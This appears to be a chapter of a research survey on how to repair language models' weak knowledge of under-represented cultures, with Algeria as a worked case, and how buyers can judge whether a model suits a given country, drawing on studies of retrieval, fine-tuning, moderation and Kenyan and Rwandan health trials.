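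## Choosing a repair

A model may answer a question about Algerian customs or opinions poorly because it lacks the knowledge, fails to express knowledge it has, or is given a false claim in the prompt. Fixing one of these faults can make another worse. After Arif and colleagues trained their three open-weight models on local customs, the share of fitting answers to prompts containing a false claim fell from 17–41% to 4–15%.

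| Fault | Repair | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Retrieval | Any model | A reliable collection of documents |
| Missing knowledge | Continued pretraining | Parameters | Large amounts of text and computing |
| Unexpressed knowledge | Naming the culture | Any model | A few words per prompt |
| Unexpressed knowledge | Asking in two languages | Any model | Twice as many questions |
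| Unexpressed knowledge | Steering | Hidden states | Finding a direction and a safe strength |
| Overridden knowledge | Training on true and false claims | Parameters | Thousands of checked examples |

### Looking up what the model lacks

Retrieval finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared web search with a collection they built from four cultural datasets. Web search raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash on multiple-choice questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%, while the collection raised it to at most 62.9%. When asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team, Gemini chose Real Madrid without retrieval and the local club Ethiopian Coffee with web search.

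The collection also had gaps. About 19% of the entries in one of its sources and 25% in another concerned the United States. The passages retrieved from it often matched the country but not the situation, or the reverse.

Nine people from each of ten countries rated how convincing they found Gemini's stories set in their country, and neither kind of retrieval improved the ratings significantly. The comparison was slightly unfair to web search because it sometimes led Gemini to summarise a topic when the prompt asked for a story. Web search also made Gemini more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype.

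*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) found that stereotyped documents that did not cover nationality still raised models' nationality-bias scores. The score rose from 17.75 to 24.09 in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 11.82 to 16.98 in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. These models are old, and newer ones may handle such documents better.

### Teaching the model with new text

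Continued pretraining trains a model on new material using its original task of predicting text. Where little text exists, developers often create more. *BYOL* (2026), for example, describes using GPT-5 to refine web text in Chichewa and Māori.

The nearest precedent for Algeria is *NileChat* (El Mekki, Atou and colleagues, 2025), which adapted Qwen2.5-3B for Morocco and Egypt. The researchers used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, to translate educational texts into the two countries' Arabic dialects. They also used it to write stories, reviews and conversations based on local news, Wikipedia articles and profiles of World Values Survey respondents. They then added web pages about thousands of local topics, such as dishes and festivals. Producing the data and continuing Qwen's pretraining on it took about 7,400 GPU-hours on A100s.

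They tested reading in each dialect separately from cultural knowledge, which another model scored from 0 to 10:

| Model | Reading, Egypt | Reading, Morocco | Culture, Egypt | Culture, Morocco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.3% | 41.4% | 2.86 | 2.31 |
| NileChat (3B) | 72.7% | 70.3% | 5.72 | 5.86 |
| Atlas-Chat-9B | 70.3% | 74.1% | 5.24 | 4.84 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.3% | 34.2% | 7.61 | 5.42 |
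| Gemma-3-12B | 75.8% | 64.9% | 8.76 | 7.09 |

NileChat's cultural scores at least doubled, but continued pretraining may not explain the whole gain, because El Mekki and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about local heritage. Atlas-Chat-9B, which its developers tuned for Moroccan dialect, did better than NileChat at reading the dialect but scored lower on knowledge of Morocco, so fluency is a poor measure of cultural knowledge. Gemma-3-12B scored higher than NileChat on knowledge of both Egypt and Morocco without special training. The judge was also a Gemma model and may have favoured models from its own family, but it still makes sense to test other existing models before planning a repair.

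Each further gain requires much more computing than the last. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) compared Japanese-capable models with up to 32 billion parameters. Average scores on three tests of Japanese culture rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing used to train on Japanese text. If raising that computing tenfold adds ten points, the next ten points require another tenfold increase. Models that began with English-centred training followed about the same trend as models trained from scratch, so the earlier training did not reduce the Japanese training needed for cultural knowledge. The trend explained 57% of the variation in scores.

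Cultural gains can also come with losses on other tasks. One Japanese version of Qwen2.5-32B improved from 49.9% to 70.5% on a Japanese quiz, but its score on mathematics problems in Japanese fell from 76.0% to 32.8%.

*Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) reports that training on cultural material improved a model that handles both images and text. Its scores rose in languages with less text, by 6.3 points in Tamil, 5.3 in Amharic, 4.8 in Bengali and 4.2 in Telugu. The largest gains came in cultural domains that the training data covered well, so this kind of training may help less with a culture's least documented customs.

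### Drawing out what the model knows

If the model already has the knowledge, naming the country in the prompt is the easiest repair, and adding the value at stake can help further. In Arif and colleagues' scenarios, prompts with both the country and a relevant value, such as avoiding offence, produced 8 to 13 points more fitting advice than prompts with only the country. Giving only the value worked no better overall than giving only the country. Most users won't know which value matters, but a company that builds an assistant could include it in the assistant's instructions.

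Asking a question in two languages can recover more information than asking in one, as it did in the mythology tests. If the two answers disagree, the user needs a source to decide between them.

Steering suits creative writing better than factual advice. It has added little to factual accuracy, but it avoids much of the stereotyping that naming a country in the prompt causes. Strong steering can still produce caricature, such as an Egyptian boy whose kite carries an image of Horus. Researchers should use the weakest steering that improves answers and have local people judge whether the results are believable.

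Steering can also transfer abilities between languages, though the evidence is not about culture. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) identified features that Gemma-2-9B used in correct English answers, then strengthened them while the model solved mathematics problems in other languages. This closed 42% of the gap between Korean and English. In Vietnamese, however, randomly chosen features worked slightly better than the selected ones.

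### Training a model to weigh claims

When a model knows something but the prompt overrides that knowledge, the best-supported repair is Arif and colleagues' training on conflicting claims. They used 5,984 scenarios from 67 countries, with example answers that corrected a false claim before giving advice. The training also made the models doubt some true claims, as described earlier, and made them less willing to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario.

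One repair that needs no training is to put the claim before the country's name in the prompt. This raised the share of answers that resisted a false claim by 21 to 33 percentage points. Arif and colleagues did not test this with true claims, which models might also resist more often, or with claims from a named source, which is how retrieved text usually appears.

### Whether concepts become finer

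None of the experiments that trained a model on new cultural text tested whether it distinguished more places or customs internally afterwards. NileChat may have a more detailed concept of Morocco, or it may have learned more facts about Morocco while its concept stayed as coarse as before.

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence. It compared Llama-2-13B with Swallow, a version of it trained on another 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. Both models were asked in Japanese when the Japanese school year begins, and the readout was applied to earlier layers. Llama-2 favoured September, the usual American answer, until the correct answer, April, appeared in the later layers. In Swallow, September appeared at only one layer, the 36th of 40. This suggests that Swallow has a weaker American default, but the result comes from a single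 question and does not test whether Swallow separates Osaka from Kyoto any better.

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) compares the internal components a model uses for a task before and after continued pretraining. It uses facts about heads of state, but researchers could apply the same design to local customs.

Arif and colleagues found that after training on conflicting claims, models' hidden states separated true claims about a country from false ones more sharply. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score rose from between 0.67 and 0.85 to between 0.94 and 0.98. Ordinary training on customs raised it by at most 0.05. Telling true claims from false ones is a different skill from telling one culture from another.

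### Alignment at the expense of diversity

A repair can also raise a model's average score while making its simulated people more alike. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured both effects. They had models play World Values Survey respondents from 14 countries and compared answers with a similarity score S. For a question with k ordered options,

S(y, y′) = 1 − |y − y′| / (k − 1)

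where y and y′ are the positions of the two answers. For unordered options, S is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. They then defined

alignment = average of S(model's answer, real person's answer)

diversity = average of 1 − S(model's answer as person i, model's answer as person j)

where i and j come from different countries. Suppose a Jordanian chose 3 on a four-point scale of trust and the model, playing that person, chooses 2. Their similarity is 0.67. If the model also chooses 2 when playing a Uruguayan, that pair adds nothing to diversity.

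Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers from 20 people per country, and tested them on 80 others per country and 31 questions. Alignment rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity fell sharply:

| Model | Before | After training on all 14 countries | After training without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
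| Llama-3-8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Real people | 37.9 | | |

People used an average of 3.61 options per question. The models used 2.06 to 2.66 before fine-tuning and 1.06 to 1.71 after it. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always chose "do not trust very much". That option is next to the most common answer and limits the average error, even though most people did not choose it.

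The diversity scores probably overstate how much diversity the models lost, because Zhang and colleagues recorded only each model's most likely answer. If 60% of people in every country chose the same option and a model's probabilities matched theirs, the model would give that option every time and score zero for diversity. The untrained models were scored the same way, so training did make the models' top answers more alike. Measuring the models' full probabilities would show how much disagreement remained.

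The harm to minorities is less consistent than the paper suggests. For the Nigerian group that models matched worst, training on all 14 countries reduced Qwen2.5-7B's alignment from 51.5 to 37.6 but raised it for Gemma-2, Qwen3 and Mistral. All six models got worse only when the training data excluded the United States and Australia.

To look for a cause, Zhang and colleagues listed the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question and pooled the lists. In most cases, less than 10% of a model's original pool remained active after fine-tuning. In most models, there were less than half as many newly active neurons as neurons in the original pool, and in Qwen2.5 about a quarter as many. They conclude that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small and largely separate part of the network.

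They present this as an interpretation, not causal proof. A useful control would be to train the same models on survey questions unrelated to culture, because learning the format could also change which neurons are most active. The number of active neurons doesn't show how well hidden states separate countries.

### Separate adapters for separate groups

If training one set of parameters on conflicting values causes flattening, giving groups partly separate parameters might prevent it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CuMA*, proposed this before *Aligned but Flattened* appeared. They kept the original model fixed and added eight adapters, which are small sets of trainable parameters:

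h′ = W₀h + Σ gᵢBᵢAᵢh

Here h is the state entering a layer, W₀ holds the layer's original parameters, BᵢAᵢ is adapter i's adjustment and gᵢ is its weight. A router chooses two adapters using the text and a description of the user, such as a 55-year-old Buddhist in Thailand. Groups with similar values can therefore share adapters.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B on World Values Survey questions. Distance is the Wasserstein distance from people's answers, so lower is better.

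| Method | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the person in the prompt | 34.9% | 0.286 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 45.5% | 0.223 |
| CuMA without the user description in the router | 47.1% | 0.197 |
| Full CuMA | 50.6% | 0.188 |

On demographic profiles left out of training, CuMA's accuracy fell only to 48.1%. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. But CuMA kept about three-quarters of its improvement in distance over full fine-tuning when the router did not use the user's description. Separating groups evidently helped accuracy more than it helped match the spread of opinion.

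Sun and colleagues argue that a single shared model must drift towards an average, but their proof assumes that such a model can represent only one cluster of answers. A language model gives each option its own probability, so it can put 40% at each end of a scale and little in the middle.

CuMA only partly solves the flattening problem. Sun and colleagues measured diversity by the share of distinct word pairs in generated text, which rose from about 0.45 to 0.52. They did not report how much answers differed between countries, the measure that collapsed in the other study. CuMA's answers for each profile also became more concentrated, which could mean that it represented the profile more accurately or that it lost differences among people who share that profile. Sun and colleagues called the performance "state-of-the-art" in an earlier version of the paper, but only competitive in the version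 published at the ACL conference. The method also needs personal details, such as religion, that users may not want to provide.

### Who benefits and who controls the text

A repair can raise a country's average score by helping only the majority. El Mekki and colleagues warn that their method may not work for languages such as Berber (Amazigh), because the model that generates the training text must already be able to write in the language. In Algeria, the same method might therefore help Arabic speakers but do little for Amazigh speakers. Researchers should report results for the two groups separately.

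Later training can undo a repair. Yamamoto and colleagues found that training on general language tests can reduce a model's cultural understanding when it changes parts of the model that contain many culture-general neurons. Developers should repeat their cultural tests after every update, including updates unrelated to culture.

New text also raises questions of consent. *DziriBERT* (2021) describes a model trained on a million Algerian tweets, and El Mekki and colleagues used dialogue from television programmes. People who post or speak in public have not necessarily agreed to have their words used to train a model. Retrieval gives communities more control, because they can correct or withdraw a document with immediate effect. Removing a text's influence from a model's parameters is much harder, and nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. Before training, developers should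 therefore agree with contributors on which texts they may use and who may later use the model.

### A repair for Algeria

Suppose an organisation runs an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and wants it to answer questions about everyday life in Algeria. People from several regions write 400 questions. The model answers 45% correctly when the prompt names Algeria, and 48% when it can also reason and answer in Arabic and French. It answers 85% correctly when the prompt includes a passage containing the answer. These invented results point mainly to missing knowledge, since the model can use the facts when the prompt supplies them.

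The organisation should first try the same questions on other models it could run. If none does much better, the best next step is retrieval from documents that Algerians have written or checked. The search must handle Algerian dialect in both Arabic and Latin letters. *DziriBERT* cites a study in which 74.6% of Algerian online content was in dialect, and 62% of that used Latin letters.

Success means closing the gap between 45% and 85%. If retrieval raises accuracy to 75%, it has closed three-quarters of the gap. Better documents or search could recover up to ten more points, but the last 15 are questions the model gets wrong even with the right passage. The organisation should also test:

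- questions about Morocco and Tunisia whose answers differ from Algeria's, to check that the model is not giving one North African answer to everything;
- passages with deliberate errors, since models rarely resist a false claim from an apparently reliable source;
- results for each region and for Amazigh communities.

A score has a margin of error of about 5 points with 400 questions and about 10 points with 100. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) reports that scores on a 100-question test in Igbo changed by up to 16 points between successive saved versions of a model. The organisation should therefore keep a second set of questions unused until the end.

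It should stop adding documents when accuracy comes within 5 points of 85%, or when two expansions in a row fail to improve accuracy by more than the uncertainty. If accuracy for any community falls by more than the uncertainty, it should undo the change that caused the fall. It should also remove material whenever its contributors withdraw permission.

Continued pretraining is worth considering only if users also need natural dialect or stories, which retrieval may not improve. Even then, a closed model may be a better choice. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), GPT-5 scored 4.44 out of 5 overall for Algeria, while a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B scored 2.09. If the organisation trains its own model, it should measure dialect and cultural knowledge separately, and probe the hidden states before and after training to see whether they distinguish customs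 in Oran from those in Constantine. It should stop training when doubling the text no longer improves answers by more than the margin of error, even if the model is still getting better at predicting Algerian text.

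## Deciding whether a model suits a country

A public body, company or developer that plans to use one model in many countries should decide separately whether it suits each country. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly across ten countries might answer 85% correctly in nine and only 35% in the tenth. Most buyers have to judge a model by its answers and by what happens when people use it.

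### Who will use the model, and in which language

A model that does well on test questions may still be of little help to its users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People who consulted these models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used another source of their choice. The experiment did not concern under-represented countries, where users may also have to ask in a language the model handles badly.

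Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, tested this difficulty in Rwanda. They collected 5,609 questions that 101 community health workers had recorded in Kinyarwanda, and experts rated answers to about 500 of them. In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 out of 5 and GPT-4o 4.53, well above local doctors and nurses, although the raters seemed to favour the models' longer answers. Four of the five models scored only 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda, while the fifth, the medical model Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable. The 0.15 is approximate because the two languages covered different questions.

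Asking in the local language doesn't always produce better answers. In the comparison of about 80 models described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that models generally answered questions about local culture better in the local language for Chinese and French, but about as well in English for most of the other 11 languages. The effect also depended on where a model was made. Models from the United Arab Emirates did so much better in Arabic that a question they had a 50% chance of answering correctly in English would have about a 72% chance in Arabic. This compares each model's Arabic answers with its own English answers, so it does not show that Emirati models know more about Arab culture than other models do. A buyer should test questions both in the local language and translated into English.

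### Which errors matter

Two models can fail in different ways on the same questions. On the locally sourced questions in *MSQA*, Chen and colleagues recorded wrong answers separately from non-answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% |

Suppose a wrong answer does w times as much harm as no answer. The two models do equal harm when 43.2w + 1.7 = 21.7w + 38.8, so w is about 1.7. GPT-5.5 does less harm below that value and might be a reasonable choice for a quiz app. At an office that advises on residence permits, a wrong answer could easily do ten times as much harm as a referral to staff, so Claude Opus 4.7 would be the better choice.

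Content moderation also involves two kinds of error, removing harmless posts and leaving harmful ones up. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), which draws on interviews with 22 experts on languages including Tamil, Swahili and Maghrebi Arabic, reports that technology companies removed Tamil news articles as dangerous speech and repeatedly failed to deal with ethnic hate speech in Swahili.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages, using public test sets rather than live platforms. The systems ranged from a list of keywords to two recent multilingual models. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than a typical native speaker at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written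 in Latin letters. Two of the three researchers work for the company Tuteliq, but the study did not test any commercial service.

They also warn that a language can look well served if a developer reports only one kind of error. For example, a filter that handles Arabic poorly might flag 5 of 100 harmless posts and 5 of 100 hateful ones. Its 5% false alarm rate would look excellent, even though it missed 95 hateful posts.

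### When suggestions change what people write

Some effects of a model are hard to notice because no single answer is wrong. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to describe a favourite food, a public figure and a festival in English, and to write an English email asking their boss for leave. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

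The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.48 to 0.54. A simple classifier could identify a writer's country 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely better than the 55% it would get by always guessing the country with more writers.

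Texts also became more alike within each country, so part of the effect was a general loss of variety. To check the direction of the effect, Agarwal and colleagues compared texts written with suggestions in one country with texts written without them in the other. Indians' writing moved towards Americans' unaided style more than Americans' writing moved towards Indians', with effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.12. Both effects are small, and the statistical tests overstate their certainty by treating 2,784 pairs of texts from 53 people as independent.

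GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. One Indian participant who wrote without suggestions described Diwali through the worship of the goddess Laxmi and the lighting of earthen lamps, while another who had suggestions wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

Indians finished writing 35% faster with suggestions and Americans 30% faster, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more, but Americans gained more only per accepted suggestion, because Indians accepted more suggestions. A company that measured only writing speed would have judged the tool a success in both countries.

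### When imported tests mislead

Organisations often have no local test and use one adapted from English. *JUBAKU* (Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a test can miss in Japan. Native Japanese speakers wrote 152 short conversations with an assistant, each with a biased and an unbiased reply to choose from. In one, a student wants to greet a white exchange student, and the biased reply is in English, on the assumption that all white people speak it.

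Nine models with 7 to 72 billion parameters chose the unbiased reply only 23% of the time on average, compared with 91% for people and 50% for guessing. On three Japanese tests adapted from English ones, the same models typically scored between just over 50% and just over 80%. A buyer who saw only the scores on the adapted tests would have had little reason to worry about stereotypes like the one in the greeting.

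The writers kept a conversation only if GPT-4o chose the biased reply, and could revise it up to three times to get that reply, so the 23% does not measure how often the models are biased in ordinary use. The imported tests had no such filter, so the gap reflects the selection of difficult items as well as their local content. Filtering the imported questions in the same way would separate the two effects. The nine "Japanese" models include three versions of the Chinese model Qwen2.5, so the result is weak evidence about models built in Japan.

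*JUBAKU* is therefore better for finding faults to fix than for estimating risk. A buyer needs a second set of questions that represents what local users ask, like the one from the Rwandan health workers. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach in Kenya, where physicians rated answers from five models and from local clinicians without knowing the source of each.

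### Evidence from Kenyan clinics

The strongest evidence comes from a trial with real patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The model was given instructions based on Kenyan guidelines, and it read the officers' notes during each visit and commented on the diagnosis and treatment.

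An earlier study in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with a similar tool. In the trial, officers with the tool again wrote better notes and treatment plans, but this did not clearly improve patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the results were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher.

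Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings. They considered 91.8% safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified in 71.6%. Having a professional check the model's advice is therefore not enough if that person often rejects good advice or accepts bad advice.

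The trial shows that a global model with local instructions can be useful in a country with relatively little training text, but not that it would be safe for patients to use alone or in a rural clinic. The clinics in the trial belong to a private urban network that already audits its care, which may have left less room for improvement.

### Who reviews failures

Someone has to check the model's answers for errors after launch, but reviewing every answer soon becomes too expensive. In Rwanda, each expert assessment cost $9.17. Rutunda and colleagues calculated that even at a tenth of that price, checking one question per working day from each of the country's 60,000 community health workers would cost more than $13 million a year.

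A random sample is far cheaper. At the full price, 1,000 assessments cost $9,170. If 4% of answers were unsafe, the sample would estimate that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. Each language needs its own sample, because a model can work well in English but produce nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. Random samples can easily miss rare but serious errors, so users also need a simple way to report them.

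The reviewers should know the language and local practice, and the organisation should decide before launch who has the authority to switch the model off. Kenya's Ministry of Health, its Digital Health Agency and other local bodies approved the earlier Kenyan study, so public institutions had a stake in the outcome.

### Global, adapted and regional models

A buyer can use a global model as it is, adapt one, or choose a model from a regional project. The last two options overlap because many regional models are adapted global ones. *OpenSeal* (2026) notes that three leading Southeast Asian families, SEA-LION, Sailor and SeaLLM, were all adapted from multilingual models developed elsewhere. LatamGPT, which Chile launched in February 2026 with more than sixty institutions across Latin America, was adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

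Supporters of regional models want control as well as better answers. According to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*, LatamGPT's developers worry that governments lose control over policy when they depend on foreign systems. A regional project can decide which texts to use and keep the model running if a foreign supplier withdraws. These may be good reasons to choose a regional model even if its answers are no better.

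Regional models usually beat the model they started from on local knowledge, but the margin varies widely. Araujo (2026) tested LatamGPT independently in *Local Knowledge at a Price*. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) gives the developer's own results for models based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.

| Regional model | Original model | Local or cultural score | General or overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatamGPT (70B) | Llama 3.1 70B | 37.6 → 39.5 | 61.5 → 45.8 |
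| SEA-LION v4.8 (120B), Burmese | Nemotron 3 Super | 0 → 37.7 | 5.0 → 31.4 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 (120B), Tamil | Nemotron 3 Super | 18.8 → 47.5 | 21.8 → 56.4 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 (30B), Tamil | Nemotron 3 Nano | 10.2 → 3.3 | 22.5 → 33.1 |

LatamGPT gained about two points on questions about Latin American culture and lost almost sixteen on a general academic test in Spanish. It still beat two newer and smaller global models, Gemma 4 31B (31.3) and Qwen3.6 27B (27.1), on the cultural questions. However, the cultural test came from the same project as LatamGPT, which may have helped the model, and Araujo tested no closed models.

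The larger SEA-LION model improved on cultural questions in all seven languages tested. The smaller one improved in four, stayed at zero in Burmese and got worse in Thai and Tamil. Both still use Nemotron's tokenizer, which splits Tamil, Khmer and Lao text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did, and extra training on Tamil does not reduce that number.

A stronger global model can match or beat a regional one. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles about 20 Latin American countries. On the questions in Spanish, the Chilean model PatagonIA scored 82.0%, about the same as GPT-4.1-mini (81.5%) but below the French company Mistral's medium and large models (83.9% and 85.4%). Questions about local knowledge that people rarely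 write down might give a different result.

African developers have also adapted models for particular services. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, fine-tuned a Llama model on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improved the overall score by 4.9% on HelpMum's own test of 100 questions. The gain is modest, and a clinic would still need to compare the model with the best global ones.

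A strong global model with local documents and instructions is the sensible starting point for most buyers. An adapted model is worth testing where the global one handles the language badly, as Nemotron did with Burmese. A regional model makes sense if it answers the buyer's own questions better, or if the buyer wants control over the system enough to accept some loss of general ability. Araujo suggests that LatamGPT's texts and test questions may outlast the model, since other models can use them through retrieval. Web search may be a poor substitute for these texts, because the audit *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models use news that is less local and less diverse than the news search engines use.

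### What to ask for before buying

Some developers publish more test results than others. SEA-LION's developer gives separate scores for seven languages and eight abilities, including culture and safety. LatamGPT's developers released its weights in June 2026 without any test results.

Even a score for each language can hide a difference between countries. Every model that Karmim and colleagues tested in Spanish did better on questions about Spain than on those about Latin America, by 2 to 10 points. A good Spanish score is therefore weak evidence that a model suits Chile. Before signing a contract, a buyer should ask for:

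- results for the country itself, with the test questions' origin and the name of whoever ran the test;
- wrong answers and non-answers as separate figures, and for moderation, missed harm as well as false alarms;
- the cost of a typical answer in each language, since GPT-4o and the other models in Rwanda used about 30% more tokens in Kinyarwanda than in English;
- permission to run its own tests and publish the results;
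- notice before the developer changes the model, with time to repeat those tests.

If the developer has no results for a country, the buyer should pay for a local test and a small supervised trial before offering the service there, and should repeat the test whenever the model changes. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results may not hold for a later model in the same clinics.
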